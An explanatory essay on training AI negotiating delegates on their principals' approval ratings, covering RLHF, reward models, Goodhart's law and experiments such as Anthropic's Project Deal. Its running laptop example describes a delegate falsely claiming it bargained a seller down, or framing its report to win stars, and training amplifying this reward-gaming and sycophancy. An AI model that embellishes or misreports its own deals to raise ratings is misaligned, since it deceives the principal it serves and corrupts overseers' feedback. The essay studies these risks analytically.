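# Training AI Delegates on Their Principals' Approval Ratings

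## AI delegates and how approval ratings become a training signal

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts for a person or an organisation in dealings with others. It may haggle over a used bicycle, book a flight, arrange a meeting time or pursue a refund. Developers can train delegates on their users' ratings. The user scores the finished task, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more frequent. This method was first used for chatbots, where it is now routine. Delegates are harder to rate because the user did not see how the deal was made. The rating therefore reflects how good the result seemed to the user, who may know little about how good it was.

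### Principals, delegates and counterparties

A delegate acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation, and deals with a counterparty, which may be a person or another agent. These terms come from economics and law. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents act in their users' interests, places AI agents in the same position as attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises the legal duties of such human agents from an American restatement of agency law. They must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within their authority, keep the principal's confidences, and deal candidly and diligently.

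*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a delegate as a system that holds a principal's preferences and has authority to take consequential actions. That authority separates it from an advisor. In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players with an AI advisor or coach could review its recommendations and draft their own offers. The AI delegate chose and carried out actions itself, and players who used it could read its rationale but could not change or veto its actions. Other designs give the principal more control. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, for example, separates deals that the delegate may accept alone from deals that need the principal's consent.

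Fully independent delegates have already traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's model Claude buy and sell their belongings without anyone signing off on any deal. The agents made 186 deals in the version of the market that counted, and participants afterwards rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7.

A delegate's work differs from answering questions because it involves a counterparty. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loyal Agents* that when a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a frank and informative answer helps the seller and weakens the buyer's position. Hua and colleagues trace such answers to how developers train general-purpose assistants. Openness, agreeableness and eagerness to reach consensus are pleasant in an assistant, but a counterparty can exploit them in a delegate.

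### A used laptop

In an invented example, a principal would pay at most $500 for a used laptop, and the seller would accept as little as $380. Negotiators call these limits reservation prices and the range between them the zone of possible agreement, since any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal.

The delegate settles at $460. The principal's surplus is the difference between the deal price and the most the principal would have paid, or $500 − $460 = $40. The whole range is worth $500 − $380 = $120, so the delegate has captured a third of the available surplus and the seller gets the other $80. Microsoft scores negotiations by this fraction, from 0 at the counterparty's ideal outcome to 1 at the principal's. A third is a respectable score by that standard, since all four models in the marketplace half of the test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, settled at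 or near 0.

The delegate then reports back. It can state the price and admit that it settled early, or it can falsely claim that it bargained a tough seller down from $550. The machine, the price and the $40 are the same in both cases, but the principal, who never learns about the $380, gives the plain report three stars and the embellished one five.

### True value, perceived value and reward

True value is how much a result serves the principal's interests, whether or not the principal can tell. In the laptop case, the $40 stands in for true value, but price is seldom all that matters. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* counts a negotiation as a success only if the delegate reached the correct outcome and breached none of the duties in its headline measure. The tested models breached a duty in 48% of the agreements they reached.

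Perceived value is how good the principal thinks the result is when asked, and an approval rating is any recorded sign of that opinion. The reward is the number that training pushes a model to increase.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinctions with symbols in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer; R-human is the ratings of individual people with limited time; and R-train is the number used in training. R-train usually imitates the human ratings automatically, because asking a person at every step would cost too much.

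The separation matters because the possible mismatches have different consequences. If the reward departs from perceived value, the model learns to produce things that strike people as bad. People can reject these, which is why Wen and colleagues regard this mismatch as the less harmful one. If perceived value departs from true value, people approve the mistake. Imitating the ratings more accurately doesn't correct it, because even a perfect imitation would reproduce the two extra stars for the fictional seller.

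OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case that did not involve language. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. No equally simple cue would show the laptop buyer what the seller was willing to accept.

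### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on human judgements or on a prediction of them. Reinforcement learning had traditionally relied on a reward from the environment, such as the points in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead inferred the reward from a person's comparisons of short segments of behaviour.

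The loop starts when a principal gives a delegate a task. The delegate carries it out and reports back, and the principal rates the result. The developer collects ratings from many principals, trains the model on them and deploys the new version. Principals then rate the new version's deals and reports, which gives the developer the next batch of ratings.

A model can be trained directly on ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a model on conversations labeled thumbs-up or thumbs-down, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. Their algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can use individual ratings, whereas standard RLHF requires comparisons between two answers to the same request.

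More often, developers use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human judgements and can then score any number of outputs that no person has seen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual steps: training a language model to follow instructions, training a reward model on human preferences, then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

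A common type of reward model scores each output and uses the difference between two scores, d, to predict which output people will prefer. The predicted probability that they prefer the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. If three in four principals prefer the embellished laptop report to the plain one, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Both reports describe the same purchase at the same price, so the entire difference comes from how they describe it.

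In the optimisation step, the language model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training this way. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the starting model's. Lambert explains that this is needed because the score is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and a strong optimiser will find where the two differ.

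Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used reactions from users of Meta's chatbot to train it. Users could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. This is strong evidence that the score tracks hearts, but it doesn't show whether a reply with a heart served its reader. Han and colleagues call the reactions practical proxies, not direct measures of satisfaction.

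The loop can run slowly or quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model for Meta's social chat characters between January 2024 and September 2025. The software company Cursor has shipped a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

### What counts as a rating

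Some ratings are answers to a question. Others are traces of what the principal did next, which developers call implicit feedback.

| Form | What the principal does | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Picks a number on a scale | Gives the purchase five stars |
| Thumb or emoji | Marks a result as good or bad | Taps thumbs-up under the report |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two results | Prefers the embellished report to the plain one |
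| Consent | Approves a proposed action | Agrees to pay $460 |
| Keeping the result | Leaves the work as it is | Does not return the laptop |
| Further use | Continues, or complains | Sends the delegate to buy a printer |

RLHF usually relies on pairwise choices. People often express them on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers may reduce to a win or loss. In a live product, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or an emoji is easier to collect, since most users see only one answer. For Cursor's coding model, Jackson and colleagues track whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

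A principal's decision to approve a deal or keep its result reflects perceived value, just as a star rating does, although it seems more reliable because the principal has acted. If a buyer approves a price of $460 because of the delegate's story about a tough seller, a developer who rewards accepted deals also rewards telling that story.

Implicit signs are also noisy, because people stop typing for many reasons. Nie and colleagues tried five, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept two, continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. Preferences from trained annotators remained their primary reward.

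Developers still have good reasons to want users' ratings. Williams and colleagues list three: the data is free, higher satisfaction serves the developer's commercial interest, and individual feedback lets a model adapt to individual tastes. Han and colleagues add that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Simulated users are an alternative, but Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

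The most serious argument for training on approval ratings is that they can reflect goals nobody has written down. Researchers developed RLHF for tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and delegation involves many such tasks. One participant in Anthropic's market told Claude that the other traders were colleagues and that it was important to come across as nice and not as a haggler. A formula that counted only dollars would penalise a delegate for honouring that request. A rating from that participant could reward the delegate for honouring it, and for respecting many other preferences that never came up in the interview.

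### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described what happened after central banks targeted monetary measures. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), banks in several countries had picked a measure that moved with inflation and used it to guide policy, and in most cases the relationship broke down. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from 1997.

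Meta's hearts followed the pattern on a small scale. Hearts were informative before any model was trained on them. Users whose first day included a larger share of hearts were more likely to stay, with odds about 8% higher for each ten percentage points. Users also tended to leave hearts when closing a conversation on a warm note. Han and colleagues then trained one version with a moderate weight on predicted hearts and another with three times that weight. Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, respectively. Helpfulness scores fell in both versions, more so in the one with the greater weight. Over-optimisation could also yield a model that kept ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, so the results show a conflict between two kinds of approval and are only indirect evidence about true value.

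*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the law. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal in the weak form and harmful in the strong form. The paper proves that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount.

A delegate in training can earn a better rating for the laptop by holding out for $420, which doubles the principal's surplus to $80, or by settling at $460 again and writing a more favorable report. Training may therefore raise the value the principal actually gets, or only the value the principal perceives. Which it does depends first on how much the principal can tell from a price and a report.

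## What principals can tell from a finished deal

The buyer of the $460 laptop knows that the price is $40 below the most they would have paid, but this doesn't show whether the delegate bargained well. To judge that, the buyer would need to know that the seller would have taken $380, or that a better delegate would have got the same laptop for $420. Sellers don't reveal their limits, and no better delegate negotiated this purchase. The buyer therefore lacks this information even when the delegate's report is honest and complete, and a false report would leave them worse off.

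How much this matters depends on what the delegate is buying. *What makes negotiators happy?* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004) contrasts goods that trade at fixed prices in transparent markets with goods such as used cars, where a wide range of prices could be appropriate. A principal can check a hotel booking against the listed rate in a minute. There is no listed rate for a used laptop, a disputed refund or a freelance fee, and a skilled negotiator can gain the most in these cases.

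People guess at the other side's limit, and their guesses tend to make the deal look better than it was. Three studies in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* found that negotiators consistently underestimate the range of possible prices and so overestimate the share of the surplus they have won. If the laptop buyer assumes that the seller's limit was $440, the range looks only $60 wide, and the buyer's $40 surplus looks like two thirds of what was available when it was actually one third.

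The paper attributes the bias to how negotiators discover their mistakes. A buyer who thinks the seller would go as low as $340 makes a very low offer, is refused and revises the estimate. A buyer who thinks the seller would never go below $440 doesn't offer less, and so never finds out that the seller would have accepted it. Over many negotiations, buyers correct the estimates that were too optimistic but keep the ones that were too pessimistic. Principals who delegate make no offers themselves, and learn about refusals only if the delegate reports them.

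### Four copies of one market

An experimenter can supply the missing comparison by giving the same job to two delegates. Anthropic did this in Project Deal, the market where Claude traded employees' belongings without asking them to approve anything. The company ran four copies of the market in parallel for a week in December 2025 on Slack, its workplace chat program, and published the results in April 2026. Each of the 69 participants received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave.

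In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the markets differed. Deals would go ahead in just one of the markets, an all-Opus one, and participants did not learn which it was until they had completed a survey.

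This design let the researchers compare the same person, and often the same item, under different delegates. The agents closed 782 deals across the four markets, and 161 items sold at least twice. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and having several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

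The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what a participant gained by having the stronger model. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
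| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so having the weaker model cost a buyer about a fifth of the price of a typical purchase. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities. For a principal, though, finding a better trading partner is part of a delegate's job.

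Participants could not make up the difference with firmer instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. When the researchers adjusted for asking price, the advantage shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less than others. Someone who remembers giving tough instructions therefore has little reason to assume that the delegate bargained hard.

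### What the participants noticed

Despite these differences, the survey's fairness ratings were nearly identical, averaging 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When asked to rank their full set of purchases and sales from each market, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 the Haiku set. Anthropic writes that people with weaker agents "didn't seem to notice" they were losing out, but that the experiment was not designed to examine the question in depth. The popular reading, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, is the stronger claim that these people had no idea.

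The fairness scores are weaker evidence than they look. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 was the fairest score. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, a participant whose weak agent paid too much for one item and sold another for too little would have rated those deals on opposite sides of 4, and the two ratings would have offset each other in the average.

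The satisfaction scores avoid this problem but are imprecise. A gain of 0.22 points with a p-value of 0.378 implies a margin of error of about half a point in either direction. The true effect of having Opus could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred their result from Opus, the stronger model. Anthropic applied a two-sided sign test and got a p-value of 0.345, which is the probability that 28 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 11. At least 20 people would have had to prefer the same model for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. Even if 61% of all users would prefer the stronger model's results, 20 or more people in a group of 28 would do so only about one time in six. The rankings may therefore have carried some information that was too weak to detect in so small a group.

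A weak preference can still be useful for training. If the 17 to 11 split reflected a real tendency, a reward model fitted to such rankings would score the Opus results higher by ln(17/11), or about 0.44. The difference is modest, but it favours the delegate that got better prices.

The participants also had more to go on than an ordinary principal, who sees only one result, because Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets before they ranked them. On the other hand, the 11 people who preferred Haiku's results were not necessarily mistaken. The markets gave people different items as well as different prices, and a book that someone wants may be worth more to them than a few dollars saved on something else. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. He would easily notice that error, but a comparison of prices would not reveal it.

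The results may not hold for other principals, because the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and traded mostly cheap things with colleagues. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached the survey's ranking questions and 52 finished it. Anthropic did not train a model on the answers, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of how a delegate would change if its developer rewarded it for such ratings.

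People's preferences also did not match results in *Choose Your Agent*, though for different reasons. Its 243 participants bargained over coloured chips in groups of three, with access to an AI advisor in one game, a coach in another and a delegate in a third. When asked which they would want if they played again, 44% chose the advisor and 19% the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate appeared to raise a group's total gains compared with earlier groups without AI. The increase was 0.084 on a scale where 1 is the most a group could earn (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help).

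An individual player's estimated gain was only 0.028, too little for anyone to notice in a single game. Some of the benefit went to other players, because offers that people wrote themselves also led to better trades in the delegate games. Many who chose the advisor liked keeping control, which is a preference about how to play. The vote for the advisor is therefore poor evidence that people misjudged their own deals. But a developer who gave people the kind of help they preferred would not have given them the kind with the best measured results.

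### What people compare a deal with

People's satisfaction with a deal follows the result only loosely, even when they bargain for themselves. They see every offer and counteroffer, so they should be better judges than a principal who sees only the outcome. Novemsky and Schweitzer had business students haggle in pairs over a used truck for up to 40 minutes. Every buyer knew of another truck for $5,500, so they could work out their surplus to the dollar. Among the 156 people who reached a deal and answered all the questions, prices ranged from $3,600 to $5,800.

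The price explained 0.7% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and 6.4% of the variation in sellers'. Buyers' and sellers' guesses about how they had done compared with others in the same role explained far more (22.8% and 16.5%), although nobody had told them what the others had agreed.

Those figures don't show which came first, since a contented buyer may simply assume that others did worse. Another of the studies tested this with the same truck exercise. The experimenter pretended to have forgotten to hand out the survey and asked one pair to announce its price to the room. The price was about $5,500 in some sessions and $4,500 in others. Hearing it changed how satisfied people were with deals they had already made. Buyers who heard the higher price reported average satisfaction of 12.9 on the sum of two 11-point scales, and buyers who heard the lower one reported 11.8. Sellers averaged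 11.8 after hearing the higher price and 12.9 after hearing the lower one.

Expectations can have a similar effect, and can even make people less happy with better deals. In three experiments, *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) compared negotiators who focused on their target, the best price they could hope for, with negotiators who focused on the worst price they would accept. Those who focused on their targets did better but were less satisfied. *First offers in negotiations* (Oesch and Galinsky) attributes the better results to more ambitious opening offers. In the last of the three experiments, the researchers reminded people of their worst acceptable price after the negotiation. This made the target-focused negotiators more satisfied, and satisfaction once again matched results.

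Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019), in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, used the same technique but held the offer constant. They asked 444 MBA students to imagine selling an apartment with a target of $520,000 and a fallback offer of $380,000 from another buyer. Every student then received an offer of $450,000. Students told to focus on the fallback rated their satisfaction with the offer at 4.74 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.05 for those who received no advice and 3.30 for those told to focus on the target. The fallback group also made the lowest average counteroffer, $510,092, while the target group's averaged $534,880.

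A single question in the buyer's message produced the effect in 201 professional salespeople. They rated their satisfaction at 5.02 when asked how the offer compared with their fallback, and at 4.31 when asked how it compared with their target. They were reacting to an opening offer in an imagined sale, so the results may not fully apply to a completed deal, but they suggest that a delegate could change its rating without saying anything untrue. Suppose the laptop buyer had hoped to pay $400 and the delegate paid $460. The delegate would probably get more stars if its report compared that price with the buyer's $500 limit than if it compared it with the $400 the buyer had hoped for.

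Novemsky and Schweitzer also tested what happens when buyers receive the comparisons they normally lack. They asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 that they would have paid up to $110 for. Each person then learned the seller's limit, what a friend had paid for a similar coin, both, or neither.

| What the buyer learned | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
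| Nothing more | 5.68 |
| A friend paid $100 | 7.31 |
| A friend paid $60 | 4.41 |
| The seller would have taken $70 | 4.73 |
| The seller would have taken $30 | 3.10 |

The coin, the price and the $30 surplus were the same in every row, but buyers were less satisfied when the seller would have taken $30 than when the seller would have taken $70. This was sensible, because their surplus was three eighths of what was available in the first case and three quarters in the second. This suggests that principals could judge a delegate's bargaining fairly well if they knew the counterparty's limit.

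But buyers who were not told the seller's limit were happier than either group that was, though the gap was not quite statistically significant for the $70 limit (p = 0.083). Even a buyer who had captured most of the surplus now knew they could have got more. A developer who told principals the limit could expect more informative but lower ratings. If delegates choose what to report, training on ratings would favour those that leave the limit out.

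An outside valuation has no such drawback when it is favorable. In another version of the coin purchase, with 202 airport passengers, some people heard from an expert appraiser that the coin was worth $120, others heard that it was worth $45, and the rest got no valuation. Average satisfaction was 6.62 after the high valuation, 4.67 with no valuation and 2.88 after the low one. The friend's price shifted satisfaction by 2.6 points without a valuation, but by only 1.6 points after a high one and a statistically insignificant 0.4 points after a low one. Recent sale prices could serve the same purpose for a laptop. They would help the principal spot an overpriced purchase, but not a good price that could have been even lower.

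How a deal was reached also affects how people judge it. Oesch and Galinsky describe experiments in which negotiators whose first offer was accepted at once began to think about what they might have got instead. According to Novemsky and Schweitzer, these negotiators were less satisfied than those who had met resistance, even when they had earned more. They also became less willing to make the first offer in their next negotiation, although going first is often an advantage.

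## How training amplifies errors in ratings

A principal who gives an embellished report two extra stars makes a small mistake about one purchase, but a developer who trains on thousands of such ratings can make embellishment the delegate's usual way of reporting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how much training amplifies such mistakes. The paper studies sycophancy, which it treats as a model's agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed, but its main theorem holds for any behaviour that can be measured in a response, including embellishment in a report about a deal.

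### How training reweights responses

In its standard form, RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the model. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each response's probability. The number β controls the balance between the reward and the penalty on this divergence. A small β makes the penalty heavy and keeps the model close to where it started, while a large β lets the reward dominate.

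This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, which for a delegate includes the task and the negotiation so far, and y is a possible response. The starting model produces y with probability π₀(y | x), and the ideal trained model with probability π\*(y | x). The reward for the response is r(x, y). Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training therefore raises or lowers each response's starting probability according to its weight, e^(β·r).

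To follow one behaviour, let g be 1 for a response that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't. Theorem 1 gives the change in its frequency:

frequency after training − frequency before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The formula takes the covariance over the starting model's responses and does not include their true value. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that responses showing the behaviour have more weight on average than those that don't.

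### The laptop report under pressure

Suppose the delegate has bought the laptop for $460 and now has to report back. The starting model embellishes 20% of its reports. Embellished reports earn a reward of 1.0 and plain ones 0.5.

At β = 2, an embellished report has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and a plain one e¹ ≈ 2.72. Embellished reports start at 20%, so their new share is (0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72) ≈ 1.48 / 3.65, or about 40%. Theorem 1 gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.75 and Z is 3.65, so the share rises by 0.75 / 3.65, or about 20 percentage points.

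| β | Embellished reports | Average reward | Principal's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 0.60 | $40 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.70 | $40 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.82 | $40 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.97 | $40 |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. The penalty also gives little protection if the developer trains in rounds and measures distance from the latest version each time. A second round at β = 2 raises the share from 40% to 65%, the same as a single round at β = 4 would produce.

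These numbers reflect a modest preference. Under the common reward model described earlier, a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of principals prefer the embellished report, which is close to the 17 to 11 split in Anthropic's Project Deal. Training multiplies the odds of embellishment by (62/38)^β, or about 7.4 at β = 4. If three in four principals preferred the embellished report, the factor would be 3⁴ = 81, and the share of embellished reports would reach 95%.

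Ratings can reward better deals too. Suppose that in 5% of attempts the starting model holds out for a price of $420 and reports it plainly, and that principals like this as much as an embellished report of a $460 purchase. In another 20% it buys at $460 and embellishes the report, and in the remaining 75% it buys at $460 and reports plainly. At β = 4, the $420 deals grow from 5% to 14% of attempts, and the embellished reports from 20% to 57%. The principal benefits, since the average surplus rises from $42 to about $46. But embellishment accounts for four fifths of the gain in reward, because it was initially four times as common and both behaviours grew by the same factor.

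### How rater bias enters the reward

Optimisation can only amplify a preference that the reward already contains. Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to comparisons in which one response shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the response with the behaviour, then average these over all pairs. This average, B, is about 0.5 if 62% of principals prefer the embellished report in every pair.

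Theorem 4 covers the case where the reward model can match people's preferences exactly. The average reward for embellished reports then exceeds the average for plain ones if and only if B is positive, and the proof shows that the gap equals B.

Real reward models make errors, and Theorem 5 bounds the effect of those errors on the reward gap. Let ε be the average error in the predicted preference probabilities, and suppose that all real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). In the laptop case, if the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the theorem still guarantees a gap of about 0.19. At 8 points it no longer guarantees a gap, although there may still be one.

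B depends on how badly the behaviour loses when it loses, as well as on how often raters prefer it. Suppose that 95% of embellished reports are skilful and beat a plain report 60% of the time, while 5% are so crude that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Embellishment wins 57% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.08. Under very weak pressure, training would therefore reduce embellishment. At β = 2, training would raise it from 20% to 35%, because the crude reports almost disappear while the skilful ones become more common. The paper gives its own examples of such reversals, which arise because e^(β·r) weights the highest-scoring responses more heavily as β grows.

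Raters who favour agreement over accuracy may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Principals who rate their own delegates are always rating answers to their own prompts.

### Picking the best of several reports

A developer can use a reward model without training the delegate. The delegate writes N reports, and the principal receives the one the reward model scores highest. Theorem 3 gives the resulting change in a behaviour g as N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response.

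In the laptop case, the principal gets a plain report only if all N drafts are plain. The chance of an embellished report is therefore 1 − 0.8^N, which is 36% for two drafts, 59% for four and 89% for ten. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the reward gap. These figures would be the same if just 51% of principals preferred the embellished report and the reward model had learned this correctly.

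### Tests of the covariance rule

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions, adding either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the error, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

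They then had a different model answer the same prompts and picked the best of N responses. As N increased, sycophancy rose where the reward had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and reward models may have preferred one style.

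Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the rule more strictly by making predictions before training began. They altered a reward model so that it rewarded headings, bullet points and similar features more or less. From the starting model's responses, they calculated how each feature covaried with the change in reward, and then carried out 54 training runs. They excluded two of the eight alterations because these had caused responses to grow out of control. For the rest, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting models. The forecasts explained 82% of the change in headings, bullet points and length.

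The exact solution overstates how far a training run of limited length will move a model. The penalty in these runs corresponds to β = 200, but after 200 training steps the features had shifted only about as much as the rule's small-β approximation gives for β values of 41 to 49. These values are still well above the β = 4 in the laptop example, although the comparison is loose because the rewards are on different scales.

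A behaviour can also spread when the reward is unbiased. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, rewarded a small model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from "another person". When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints, it showed almost no such tendency. Following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following hints was correlated with reward early in training. By the same logic, if a delegate's dramatic reports tend to come after hard bargaining, a reward based only on price could make its reports more dramatic.

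### When the ratings do no harm

If plain reports earned 1.0 and embellished ones 0.5, the same mechanism would help the principal, and training at β = 4 would cut embellishment from 20% to about 3%. Under strong optimisation pressure, a few very persuasive embellishments can reverse this result unless plain reports also do well among the highest-scoring responses. In the sycophancy experiment, reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so approval-based training doesn't always reward flattery.

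Amplification is also slight if the starting model almost never embellishes. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting frequency. If one report in a thousand is embellished before training, training at β = 4 raises the share only to 0.7%, but the stronger pressure at β = 20 would raise it to 96%. Only a behaviour that the starting model never produces is safe from reweighting at any β. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it.

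### Three ways a high rating can mislead

The laptop buyer's extra stars are a predictable error caused by the report. Ratings also go wrong in other ways, and the remedies differ. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have classified the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and three of their categories matter most for delegates.

**Selecting on random error.** A principal in a good mood may give five stars to an ordinary deal. Training that favours the highest-rated deals will therefore favour some that were rated generously by chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the size of this effect when a rating equals true value plus independent, normally distributed error. If true value is also normally distributed, with variance V, and the error has variance E, then a deal rated one point above average has an expected true value only V/(V + E)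 points above average. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. In the used-truck negotiations described earlier, price explained 0.7% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction. If the rest had been random error of this kind, less than 1% of any gain in satisfaction would have been real.

Random error of this sort slows progress but doesn't reverse it, since a higher rating still indicates a somewhat better deal. Averaging over many principals reduces the error. Progress can reverse, however, if some errors are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the highest ratings correspond to lower true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with such errors a model can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty.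 The reward models they examined showed no sign of errors this extreme.

**Training can push a delegate past the point where ratings track value.** Before training, a delegate's longer reports may well describe more thorough bargaining, so a reward model may learn to score length highly. Training then produces reports far longer than any the reward model learned from, and length no longer indicates thorough bargaining. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The model being trained on those scores kept apologising until the run collapsed. Such failures are hard to anticipate because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, mild optimisation may show no sign of them. Fresh ratings can help, since people who see reports filled with apologies will mark them down.

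**Influencing the rater.** The false story about a tough seller raises the rating by changing what the principal believes. Collecting more ratings would only reinforce the error, because each new principal hears the same kind of story. The delegate can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, if some of its early reports happened to mislead people and those reports scored well.

### Over-optimisation curves

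Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of what happens as a model is optimised harder against an imperfect reward. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

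The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·log d)
- best of N: d × (a − b·d)

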